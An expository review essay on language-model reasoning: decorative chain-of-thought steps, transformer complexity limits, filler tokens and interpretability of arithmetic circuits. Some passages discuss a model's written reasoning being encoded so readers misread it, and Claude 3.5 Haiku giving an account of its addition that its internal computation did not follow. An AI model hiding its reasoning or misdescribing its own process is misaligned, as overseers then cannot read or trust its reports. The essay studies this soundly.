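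They compare four versions of the text for each step $s$. The step and the text before it, $C$, can each be either as the model wrote them or with slightly altered numbers, marked here as $s'$ and $C'$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model then gives the answer it reached after its full chain of thought. The step's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|p(C, s) - p(C, s')| + |p(C', s) - p(C', s')|\,\Big)$$

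The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier text is intact. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier text is faulty. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less.

The study first appeared in 2025, and a version from May 2026 includes newer models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers that came before a correct check, and the model gave the wrong answer even though the check contained the right one.

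The score probably exaggerates how many steps are useless. The researchers ask for an answer immediately after each step, and early in a long solution the model is unlikely to answer correctly whatever the step contains. A step that sets up the correct equation could therefore score close to zero, although everything after it depends on that equation. The researchers do find that later steps tend to score higher. They also describe their method as approximate and say it may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

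Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so some of the steps clearly matter. But the preserved accuracy shows only that the model can answer from the remaining text. The model may still have needed the deleted steps to write that text, just as someone writing a proof may need every line even if a reader can learn the result from the last few.

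A third test avoids this problem. The researchers trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 solutions with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. On new problems from the same set, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its solutions shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but it is one third. So about a third of what the model used to write was unnecessary for problems of this kind.

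All eleven models in the study are open models that anyone can download and run. The method requires a model's probabilities and raw chain of thought, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private, so the range of 30% to 60% does not directly apply to their models. Larger models tended to have fewer decorative steps, so the share in these companies' models could be lower. However, Kimi-K2.6 is very large and still had more decorative steps than Nemotron3-Super-120B.

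### Text that takes part in a computation without describing it

Kambhampati's group presented *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper's main claim is narrower than the claim that models retrieve approximately. The group argues that the text before an answer can have a meaning but doesn't have to, and that any meaning may be a coincidence that comes from the readable solutions in the training data. People therefore shouldn't trust an answer just because the steps look sensible, and should check the answer itself.

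The group has evidence that this is a practical problem. In one of its studies, people who saw a model's intermediate text, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers. In another, the long, meandering traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked best for training a second model, but people rated them the hardest to understand.

All this could be true of a model that carefully computes its answers. Concluding that no reasoning took place also requires assuming that any reasoning would appear in the text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives good grounds for rejecting that assumption.

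They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, which leaves just enough time to read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results, possibly in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the work, so another reader could easily misunderstand the board. A language model is in a similar position, because only the text carries new information from one forward pass to the next.

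Their other example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and comes up in many counting problems. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A machine calculates the Catalan number 42 as 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. It needs every number it has written so far, but someone who saw only those numbers couldn't be sure what rule produced them. The machine could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The page would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Anyone who read these as Catalan numbers would think they were all wrong, but the machine would still reach the right answer.

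Levy and colleagues show that a model could write in code, but not that any particular model does. Their account also fits poorly with the models trained on shuffled traces. Those traces had no connection to the maze being solved, so training on them shouldn't have taught the models to store information about the maze in their traces.

People also explain themselves inaccurately. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the rightmost pair, but they gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and nobody mentioned the pair's position. Inaccurate explanations don't show that people never reason, so they don't show that models never reason either.

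The comparison is limited because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers. A closer human equivalent is rough work on paper. If somebody secretly changed a digit in a half-finished multiplication, the person working it out would probably get the wrong product. Kambhampati is right to find it striking when a model gives the same answer whatever its rough work contains, because people don't usually do that.

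### The argument from statistics

Two papers from late 2025 reach a similar conclusion from how language models work in general, without relying on experiments with written steps.

Højer describes a language model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The state is the text the model can see, $x$, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, written $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$. He argues that training makes these probabilities match the regularities in the data but does not enforce logic, so any apparent logic in the output is a regularity that happens to hold approximately.

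He proposes two ways to measure how closely it holds. Suppose that $t$ rewrites a problem without changing its logic, for instance by giving the people in it different names. The first measure, $\epsilon$, is a limit on how much the model's predictions change:

$$d\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ is the largest difference in the probability that the two predictions give to any set of tokens. The second, $\delta$, concerns a rule of logic. Whenever $y$ follows from $x$ by that rule, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. A perfectly logical system would have zero for both.

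The measures are useful, but the Markov chain description proves little, since it fits any computer with a finite memory. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that can read 100,000 tokens at once has about $10^{500,000}$ possible states. That is far too many to store in a table, so the network has to compute its predictions, and the description doesn't specify how. The small transformer that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply also assigns probabilities to the next token, and it does so by multiplying. Højer adds that good results on his measures would show only that the model's predictions are stable. It seems he would refuse to call a model's process reasoning even if it never broke a rule of logic, which would make his objection one about how to define "reasoning".

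*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models only appear to reason abductively, because they learned from text by people who did. Abduction means inferring a likely cause from its effects, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick oil, then adds that the battery is most likely "based on your description", although the user hasn't described anything except the cold. It picks a favourite because people often end such answers that way.

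That answer is an invented example, not a test result. The paper's better point is that proposing an explanation is different from testing it, and that a language model by itself only proposes. This fits Kambhampati's account of generating and testing. It applies less clearly to reasoning models, which can look for mistakes in what they have written, although Zhao and colleagues found that some of these checks are decorative.

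### What the hypothesis rules out

A hypothesis about how models work should rule something out, and the one Floridi and colleagues propose rules out almost nothing. Their replies to five objections include the argument that a model that beats people on a reasoning test may have seen many similar problems in training, while one that fails on a small variation had learned only a template. They also argue that better explanations from newer models show a closer statistical approximation of human language, and that a future model with a special component for abduction would confirm that today's models lack one. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they can explain almost any result. Floridi and colleagues do write that people can adapt to a puzzle with a twist unlike any training example, while a language model "may fail", but this would be a prediction only if they had written "will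 fail".

Kambhampati's hypothesis has the same weakness unless "approximate" is given limits. Any correct solution resembles something in a large enough collection of text, and Domingos's formula can express a network's output as a sum over its training examples even when the network calculates. "Stitching together" is also vague. It could mean anything from copying pieces of old solutions to composing them, and many people would call composing a form of reasoning.

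He says enough elsewhere to make the hypothesis testable. Besides doubting that models usually learn the algorithm for the problems they solve, he thinks that there is a limit, which he calls the inference horizon, to how far their training lets them follow a series of steps. In his view, this limit is what Apple's researchers ran into. The hypothesis would then rule out at least three things:

- A model that trained on short versions of a problem keeps solving much longer ones, with no more errors than a small, constant chance of a slip per step would produce.
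- A model solves problems that look nothing like its training data as reliably as familiar ones that need the same number of steps.
- Researchers find a part of the network that carries out a general procedure, and altering that part changes the answers as the procedure predicts.

The maze models have passed none of these tests that anyone has tried on them, so approximate retrieval remains a fair, if loose, description. The first two tests are hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. They can't check a critic's suggestion that it contained something similar or a company's claim that it didn't.

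Kambhampati accepts that newer models seem to have pushed the inference horizon further, and he attributes this to more examples and cleverer rewards. He may be right, but if the horizon moves whenever a model gets past it, no success can count against his view. To make the claim testable, he would have to say in advance roughly where the horizon is for a particular model and type of problem. He does seem open to being wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that a fake theory is worse than admitting to having none, a standard that also applies to his own hypothesis.

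## What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

Kambhampati's inference horizon would be a product of training, so better training could move it. Complexity theorists have found a different limit that follows from the transformer's design and holds for any training data. It applies to a model that has to answer immediately, and most of it disappears when the model can write down intermediate steps. Højer accepts this mathematical result, as do Kempt and Lavie.

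### A fixed number of layers

A transformer with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation per token, however long the question is. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, so the extra computation for a longer text is done in parallel. This works well for tasks that can be divided up, such as counting votes, where a thousand people can each count one pile. It is a problem when each step needs the result of the step before, because those steps have to be done in order.

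Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this approach as the best fit for a design that computes in parallel layers. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. If the gates work in parallel, the depth is the time the circuit takes.

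- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially. A gate may have any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Extra helpers are enough for these problems. They include adding long lists of numbers, so the limit doesn't rule out Levesque's sum.
- NC1 allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels.
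- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, working one step after another.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. Most researchers believe the three classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass can't solve any problem outside TC0. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that, for a text of $n$ tokens, every number inside the network has at most $c \log n$ bits, where $c$ is a constant. This is enough to keep track of token positions, which takes 20 bits for a text of a million tokens, but not to pack the whole text into one number, as a network with unlimited precision could. Real models use a fixed precision, often 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter than the assumption once texts are long enough.

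The proof replaces the network with a circuit, one part at a time. Most parts of a layer take in a few short numbers and give out another. An input of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only

$$2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$$

possible values, so a lookup table with $n^c$ rows can replace the part, and a circuit three gates deep can do the work of the table. Attention also has to add up contributions from all $n$ positions. Circuits with threshold gates can do this at some fixed depth $s$. For a network with $L$ layers, the whole circuit then has depth

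$$3 + (9 + 2s)L$$

and $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. So a single forward pass is equivalent to a fixed number of rounds of table look-ups and additions. With Levesque's Book B, by contrast, the number of rounds grows with the question.

### Tracking five cups

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use an example that resembles a street game. Five cups stand in a row, somebody swaps two at a time, and at the end a player has to say where each cup is. With the cups labelled A to E, a short game might go like this:

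| Positions swapped | Cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a player with a table of 1,200 rows could follow any number of swaps. But each look-up needs the result of the one before. Mathematicians call the 120 ways of rearranging five things the symmetric group S5. The word problem of S5 is to find the combined effect of a series of these rearrangements. Merrill and colleagues show that the same problem arises in more useful tasks, such as following a chess game from a list of start and end squares, or keeping track of the variables in a program.

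A team of players can finish sooner by combining swaps before they know where the cups are. The first two swaps together move the cup in position 1 to position 5, the cup in 3 to 1 and the cup in 5 to 3. The last two move the cup in 1 to 2, the cup in 2 to 4 and the cup in 4 to 1. Following each position through both lists gives

$$1 \to 5, \quad 2 \to 4, \quad 3 \to 2, \quad 4 \to 1, \quad 5 \to 3$$

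which matches the last row of the table. With a thousand swaps, the team can combine 500 pairs at once, then 250 pairs of results, and so on, and finish in ten rounds. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round. This puts the game in NC1.

To put it in TC0, somebody would have to find a method that needs the same number of rounds at every length. This is possible for a light switch, because only the number of flips matters and a network can count them all at once. The order of the swaps does matter in the cup game. Even so, a fixed number of rounds is enough for up to four cups, because mathematicians can break that game down into a few stages that are each no harder than counting. They can't do this for five cups or more. (The same property of S5 explains why there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree.)

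### Why five cups are as hard as anything in NC1

In 1986, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that any problem in NC1 can be turned into a game with five cups. The idea behind his proof is a way of using swaps to test whether two statements are both true. The player makes these four moves, leaving out any whose condition is false:

1. Swap positions 1 and 2 if the first statement is true.
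2. Swap positions 2 and 3 if the second statement is true.
3. Swap positions 1 and 2 if the first statement is true.
4. Swap positions 2 and 3 if the second statement is true.

If only one statement is true, the player makes the same swap twice and the cups end up where they started. If both are true, A B C becomes B A C, then B C A, then C B A, then C A B. The cups end up in a different order, so the player knows both statements are true.

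To test longer formulas, the player uses sequences like this one as the moves of a larger sequence. With three cups this fails at the second level, because the moves are now rotations of the same three cups, and they cancel since their order makes no difference. With four cups it fails one level later. With five there are always moves whose order matters, so the player can nest sequences to whatever depth the formula requires. Each level makes the game four times as long, but a formula in NC1 has only logarithmically many levels, so the game's length stays polynomial.

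A fixed-depth circuit that could follow five cups at every length could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. So by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, a transformer can't follow five cups at every length in a single forward pass unless TC0 equals NC1. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, proving such a limit unconditionally for one common type of transformer would also settle questions about circuits that existing techniques can't handle.

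The words "at every length" also matter because, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, their negative results apply only once the input is long enough. If two layers were enough for one round of combining swaps, an 80-layer network could do forty rounds, which would cover about a trillion swaps. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a large commercial model to fail at any cup game a person could type in.

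The fixed number of layers matters more for problems that nobody knows how to shorten in this way. One such problem is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". This problem is among the hardest in P. If it were in TC0, or even in NC1, every other problem in P would be too, which hardly anybody believes. Some chains of ten thousand deductions probably need thousands of sequential steps, and a network with 80 layers can't perform them in a single pass.

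### How much each number of written steps adds

The cup game becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after every swap. To write the next arrangement, it needs only the previous one, the next swap and the matching row of the 1,200, so a longer game doesn't require more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can, by writing one step per input symbol, simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, attention finds the next input symbol and the rest of the network looks up the new state. The paper also covers what a transformer can do with fewer or more steps.

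| Written steps, for an input of $n$ tokens | If $n$ is 1,000 | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | About 10 | Nothing that needs more than logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | About 1,000 | Anything a finite automaton can, including the cup game |
| Any polynomial, such as $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps hardly helps, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem where it does. For the last row, they had the transformer simulate a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine has just written and which way its head moved, and attention retrieves what the machine last wrote in the current cell. A chain of $t$ tokens can therefore do anything a Turing machine can do in $t$ steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer on an input of length $n$ in roughly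 $n^2 + t^2$ steps, so a polynomial number of tokens can't take a model beyond P.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer's depth limits how much work it can do in sequence without written steps, but that with $T$ written steps it can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can.

The positive results need some idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention goes entirely to the best matches, and they slightly generalise the way a transformer rescales its numbers between layers. They also think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Most of these results treat the model as giving a yes or no answer, whereas a real language model picks each token partly at random. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) allowed for this randomness in *On the Representational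 Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that models with a chain of thought can match Turing machines that make random choices, if the models' numbers have unlimited precision.

Schuurmans's proof showed that look-ups in a loop with a memory can perform any computation. These theorems show that which problems a model can solve depends on how many of its look-ups can use the results of earlier ones.

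### Looped models

A transformer can also take more steps in sequence without writing text. A looped transformer sends its internal results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews what is known about such models. With the same number of iterations, a looped transformer can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, and if that number is only logarithmic, it can do strictly more.

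In the cup game, ten written tokens can carry only ten tokens' worth of information about a thousand swaps, while each of ten loops updates the network's results at all thousand positions, as the method of combining pairs requires. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a logarithmic number of loops is enough to simulate any finite automaton and to determine whether a path connects two points in a graph. But when a problem's steps must be done in order, a model still needs about as many loops as it would written steps, and the loops leave no text to read.

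### What a row of dots can do

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. This is the filler-token experiment that Kempt and Lavie mention.

The main task was a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short strings of digits and has to determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. A list of twelve strings has 220 sets of three to consider.

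Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers (four layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch on ten million puzzles. On lists of six strings, the models could learn the task with or without dots before the answer. On lists of twelve, the models with dots got 100% right. The models that had to answer at once got 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long.

The dots give the network more places to work. It can add the first and second strings at one dot, and the first and third at another. The next layer checks, at every dot at once, whether some other string completes the sum. The last token then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. Pfau and colleagues have some evidence that the network works this way. They took a model trained on lists of fourteen strings with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer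 to answer from fewer dots. With 60% of the dots, or about 110, it was 98% accurate. Fourteen strings make 91 pairs, so about that many dots should be enough.

But dots can't help with the cup game. When a model writes a chain of thought, the top layer's result determines the next token, which carries that result back to the bottom layer. If the next token will be a dot regardless of the result, it carries nothing back. The model can still use its internal results from earlier dots when it processes later ones, but each layer receives them only from lower layers, so no sequence of dependent computations can pass through more layers than the network has. In the theory, a question followed by a polynomial number of dots is a longer question, and a single pass over it stays within TC0.

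Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that, under idealised assumptions about attention, a transformer with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Blank tokens can therefore add a good deal of parallel computation, but no number of them can replace a written result that the next step depends on. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows an even larger gap between written steps and blank tokens for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only one position. That transformer needs about as many written steps as there are digits to determine whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, but it needs more than polynomially many blank tokens to do the same. Ordinary transformers can spread their attention and count the ones in a single pass, so the result has little bearing on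 them.

The models learned to use dots only when half of their training examples had dots and the other half had a chain of thought that listed the sums of all the pairs. When every example had dots, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When the chains of thought were more like a person's, with later steps depending on what earlier steps had found, the models didn't learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

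Ordinary text is mostly of this last kind, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Earlier tests had found no benefit for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, and the results don't show what newer ones can do.

The maze models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on shuffled traces may use those traces the way these models use dots. The mazes were all the same size, so the theorems don't rule this out.

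### Shortcuts that run out

A transformer may avoid working step by step even on a problem that people would always solve that way. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied networks that follow an automaton using far fewer layers than steps, a kind of solution they call a shortcut. Combining the swaps in pairs is one example, and they proved that every finite automaton has a similar shortcut, with depth logarithmic in the number of steps. Many automata also have shortcuts of constant depth, but those that contain the five-cup game do not unless TC0 equals NC1.

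To test whether transformers learn these shortcuts in training, they trained models with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs, to output the state after every input. The best of 20 runs got more than 99% right on new sequences for every automaton, including the five-cup game. The harder automata needed more layers. The models can't have memorised the answers, because they were trained on at most a million sequences, and even with only two possible inputs there are about $10^{30}$ sequences of that length.

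The shortcuts failed on sequences unlike those in training. The light switch is the clearest case. A person would follow it flip by flip, but a transformer can use attention to count all the flips and then decide whether the count is odd. It has to learn separately whether each count is odd. In a random sequence of 100 inputs, the number of flips is nearly always between 35 and 65, so training includes almost no examples with 80. Accuracy fell as flips became more or less common than they had been in training, and the errors depended on the count as this explanation predicts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

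A recurrent network, an older design that updates a memory after each input, made no mistakes on these tests. Transformers also made none when Liu and colleagues trained them to write down the state after each input and used attention that favoured recent tokens. So with written steps, transformers learned a procedure that also worked at lengths absent from their training data.

This complicates one way of testing Kambhampati's hypothesis, which is to see whether a model that does well on short problems fails on longer ones. Such a model may be imitating solutions from its training data, as he suggests. But the light-switch network fails in the same way, apparently because it calculates the answer by counting and has learned part of that method only for familiar counts. Failures on longer problems show that something in the model depends on its training examples, but we need further evidence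 to tell whether the model has stored solutions or only partly learned a calculation.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, cites the shortcuts to argue that a network without an explicit loop in its design may still be able to do the equivalent computation.

### What training finds

A theorem that no setting of the weights can solve a problem also applies to every trained model, because training only chooses among possible settings. Theorems that a transformer can solve a problem, like the universality proofs, show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that their positive results don't show that transformers can learn to use written steps effectively. Boman adds that a model's failure at a task doesn't prove that its design makes the task impossible.

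Both kinds of theorem usually concern exact answers at every input length. A model that gets 99% of cup games right up to a thousand swaps may be good enough in practice, and the theorems neither guarantee nor rule out such a model. They also don't establish how many examples the training would take. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some training runs reached a good solution while others with the same design and data did not, and some got worse as training continued.

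Pfau and colleagues' experiment with dots shows that a network may fail to learn a solution even when weights that implement it exist. Training their small network on a mixture of dots and listed sums produced weights that solve 3SUM with the help of dots, so such weights exist. Training the same network on the same puzzles with dots alone never produced them.

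## What has been found inside the models

Anyone with a model's weights can look for the solution that training found, without relying on theorems about what it could have found. This is difficult because the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have made the most progress on addition, because it has several well-known methods and each would leave different signs inside a network.

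### Tracing activations and weighing documents

One approach is to study activations, the numbers a network calculates between question and answer. Each transformer layer has attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes information one position at a time. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which becomes active when its inputs match some pattern.

To find out which parts of a model affect its answer, researchers replace one part's activation with its activation on a different question and see how much the answer changes. Studdiford and Lupyan did this with attention heads. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a task.

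The other approach asks which training documents contributed to an answer. One could remove a document, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect instead. If $f$ is the log-probability the model gives to its answer, the estimated influence of document $x$ is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

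Here $\nabla L(x)$ describes how training on the document changes the model's weights, and $\nabla f$ describes how the answer changes with those weights. The matrix $H$ accounts for the rest of the training data, which constrains some weight changes more than others. Apart from $H$, this is the same kind of overlap Domingos used to measure the similarity between a question and a training example.

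### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after 10 is 3. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how small transformers learn to do this. The network had one layer and a 113-hour clock, according to a summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). On that clock, 100 + 50 is 37.

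There are only 12,769 possible questions. The network first learned the answers to its training examples but did badly on new questions. Later in training, it quite suddenly began to get the new ones right, a change researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. If one hour is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19, then 100 is a turn of 318.6 degrees and 50 is a turn of 159.3. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn and another 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The network combines the turns with identities from school trigonometry, such as

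$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

where $\omega$ is the size of one hour's turn. It then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. On the clock just described, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore uses several clocks that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer gets the top score on all of them.

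This is an algorithm, although nobody programmed it. It should work for all 12,769 questions if the network's numbers are precise enough. But the network has no input for the number 114, and a clock with 120 hours would need different angles, so the network couldn't handle either without more training.

Partway through training, the network contained both stored answers and a general method for calculating them. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotations developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised examples, and that training later removed the memorised part.

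Similar networks don't always learn the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second method, nicknamed "Pizza", that also uses circles. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to do ordinary addition on numbers with several digits and checked its whole algorithm, including the rare cases that training can miss.

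### Rules of thumb in larger models

All these networks trained on arithmetic alone. A general language model learns addition from ordinary text and may learn a less tidy method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four such models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. It used only numbers that a model reads or writes as a single token, which for the smaller Llama means numbers up to 1,000.

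"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on questions it answered correctly. In each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the answer.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score, though none of them computes the answer alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important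 neurons to such a pattern, though an overlap of only 60% was enough to count as a match.

Researchers tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell further on questions that fitted the pattern than on those that didn't. Damaging one row of a lookup table, by contrast, would spoil only one answer.

The mechanism is better described as a combination of rules. That doesn't make it inferior in principle. If one rule says that the answer is between 150 and 159 and another says that it ends in 8, only 158 is left, and a system whose rules were always right would never make a mistake. But the rules in the Llama model are unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find fewer relevant neurons for the questions it got wrong, but they found slightly more. Those neurons gave the right answer less support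 in total. So there is probably no clearly defined set of questions that a user could learn to avoid.

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum near 48,000, so the model would need more neurons or another method for larger numbers. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that process numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

The same paper also examined Pythia-6.9B at several points during training. The rules were already the main source of correct answers when the model first became reasonably good at arithmetic, and they built up gradually after that. There was no sign of a general method replacing them, unlike in the modular addition network, where one did.

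### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They proposed that a model represents a number $a$ by its size and its position on four circles, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

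$$a,\quad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

GPT-J represents each number as a helix, a spring shape that combines a line with circles of different periods. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. When the model adds two numbers, attention heads copy their helices to the last token position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that into an answer.

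Researchers tested whether a helix formula captures how GPT-J represents numbers. They gave the model a question with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with one calculated from the formula for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, even though the formula has only nine terms. Substituting the model's own complete representation of the right number raised the score by 8.34. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's success wasn't just due to its flexibility.

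Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but their accounts don't necessarily conflict, because they partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to a single point on the circle with period 10 responds when the sum ends in a particular digit, such as 5, and the bag-of-rules account includes that same rule. The accounts still differ in substance, because the helix account predicts that nine terms can stand in for a number throughout the calculation, while the other account neither predicts this nor rules it out. The replacement experiment supports the prediction quite well.

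The evidence that the models use the same algorithm as the small modular network is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, so it is still a hypothesis that the models use the trigonometric identity. Their formulas for individual neurons recovered about 75% of the real neurons' performance. The sum's helix also explained less of Llama 3.1-8B's behavior, although Llama was by far the most accurate of the three models.

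If the helix's four circles count equally and the model scores each possible answer by how closely it matches the sum on all four, a little noise should produce errors of ten far more often than errors of one. The right answer scores 4. A number off by ten scores 3.8, because it matches perfectly on three of the circles, while a number off by one scores about 1.1. All three models did worse with larger numbers, which the circles alone don't explain.

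### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024 and since superseded. Each of its neurons tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for its MLPs with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features activated which others for a given question, then tested the result by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

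The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at near 92, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign of that procedure in the features they traced. They explain that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately, and that its descriptions imitate what people write. The model's explanation came after the calculation, just as the shoppers' reasons came after they had chosen their stockings. The explanation is a poor basis for deciding whether the model calculated, because the model did calculate,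 but by a different method from the one it described.

The last-digit path contains a small lookup table of one-digit sums, much like the multiplier's table of one-digit products. The model uses the same entries in very different contexts. The feature for 6 + 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where something begins at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It is also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

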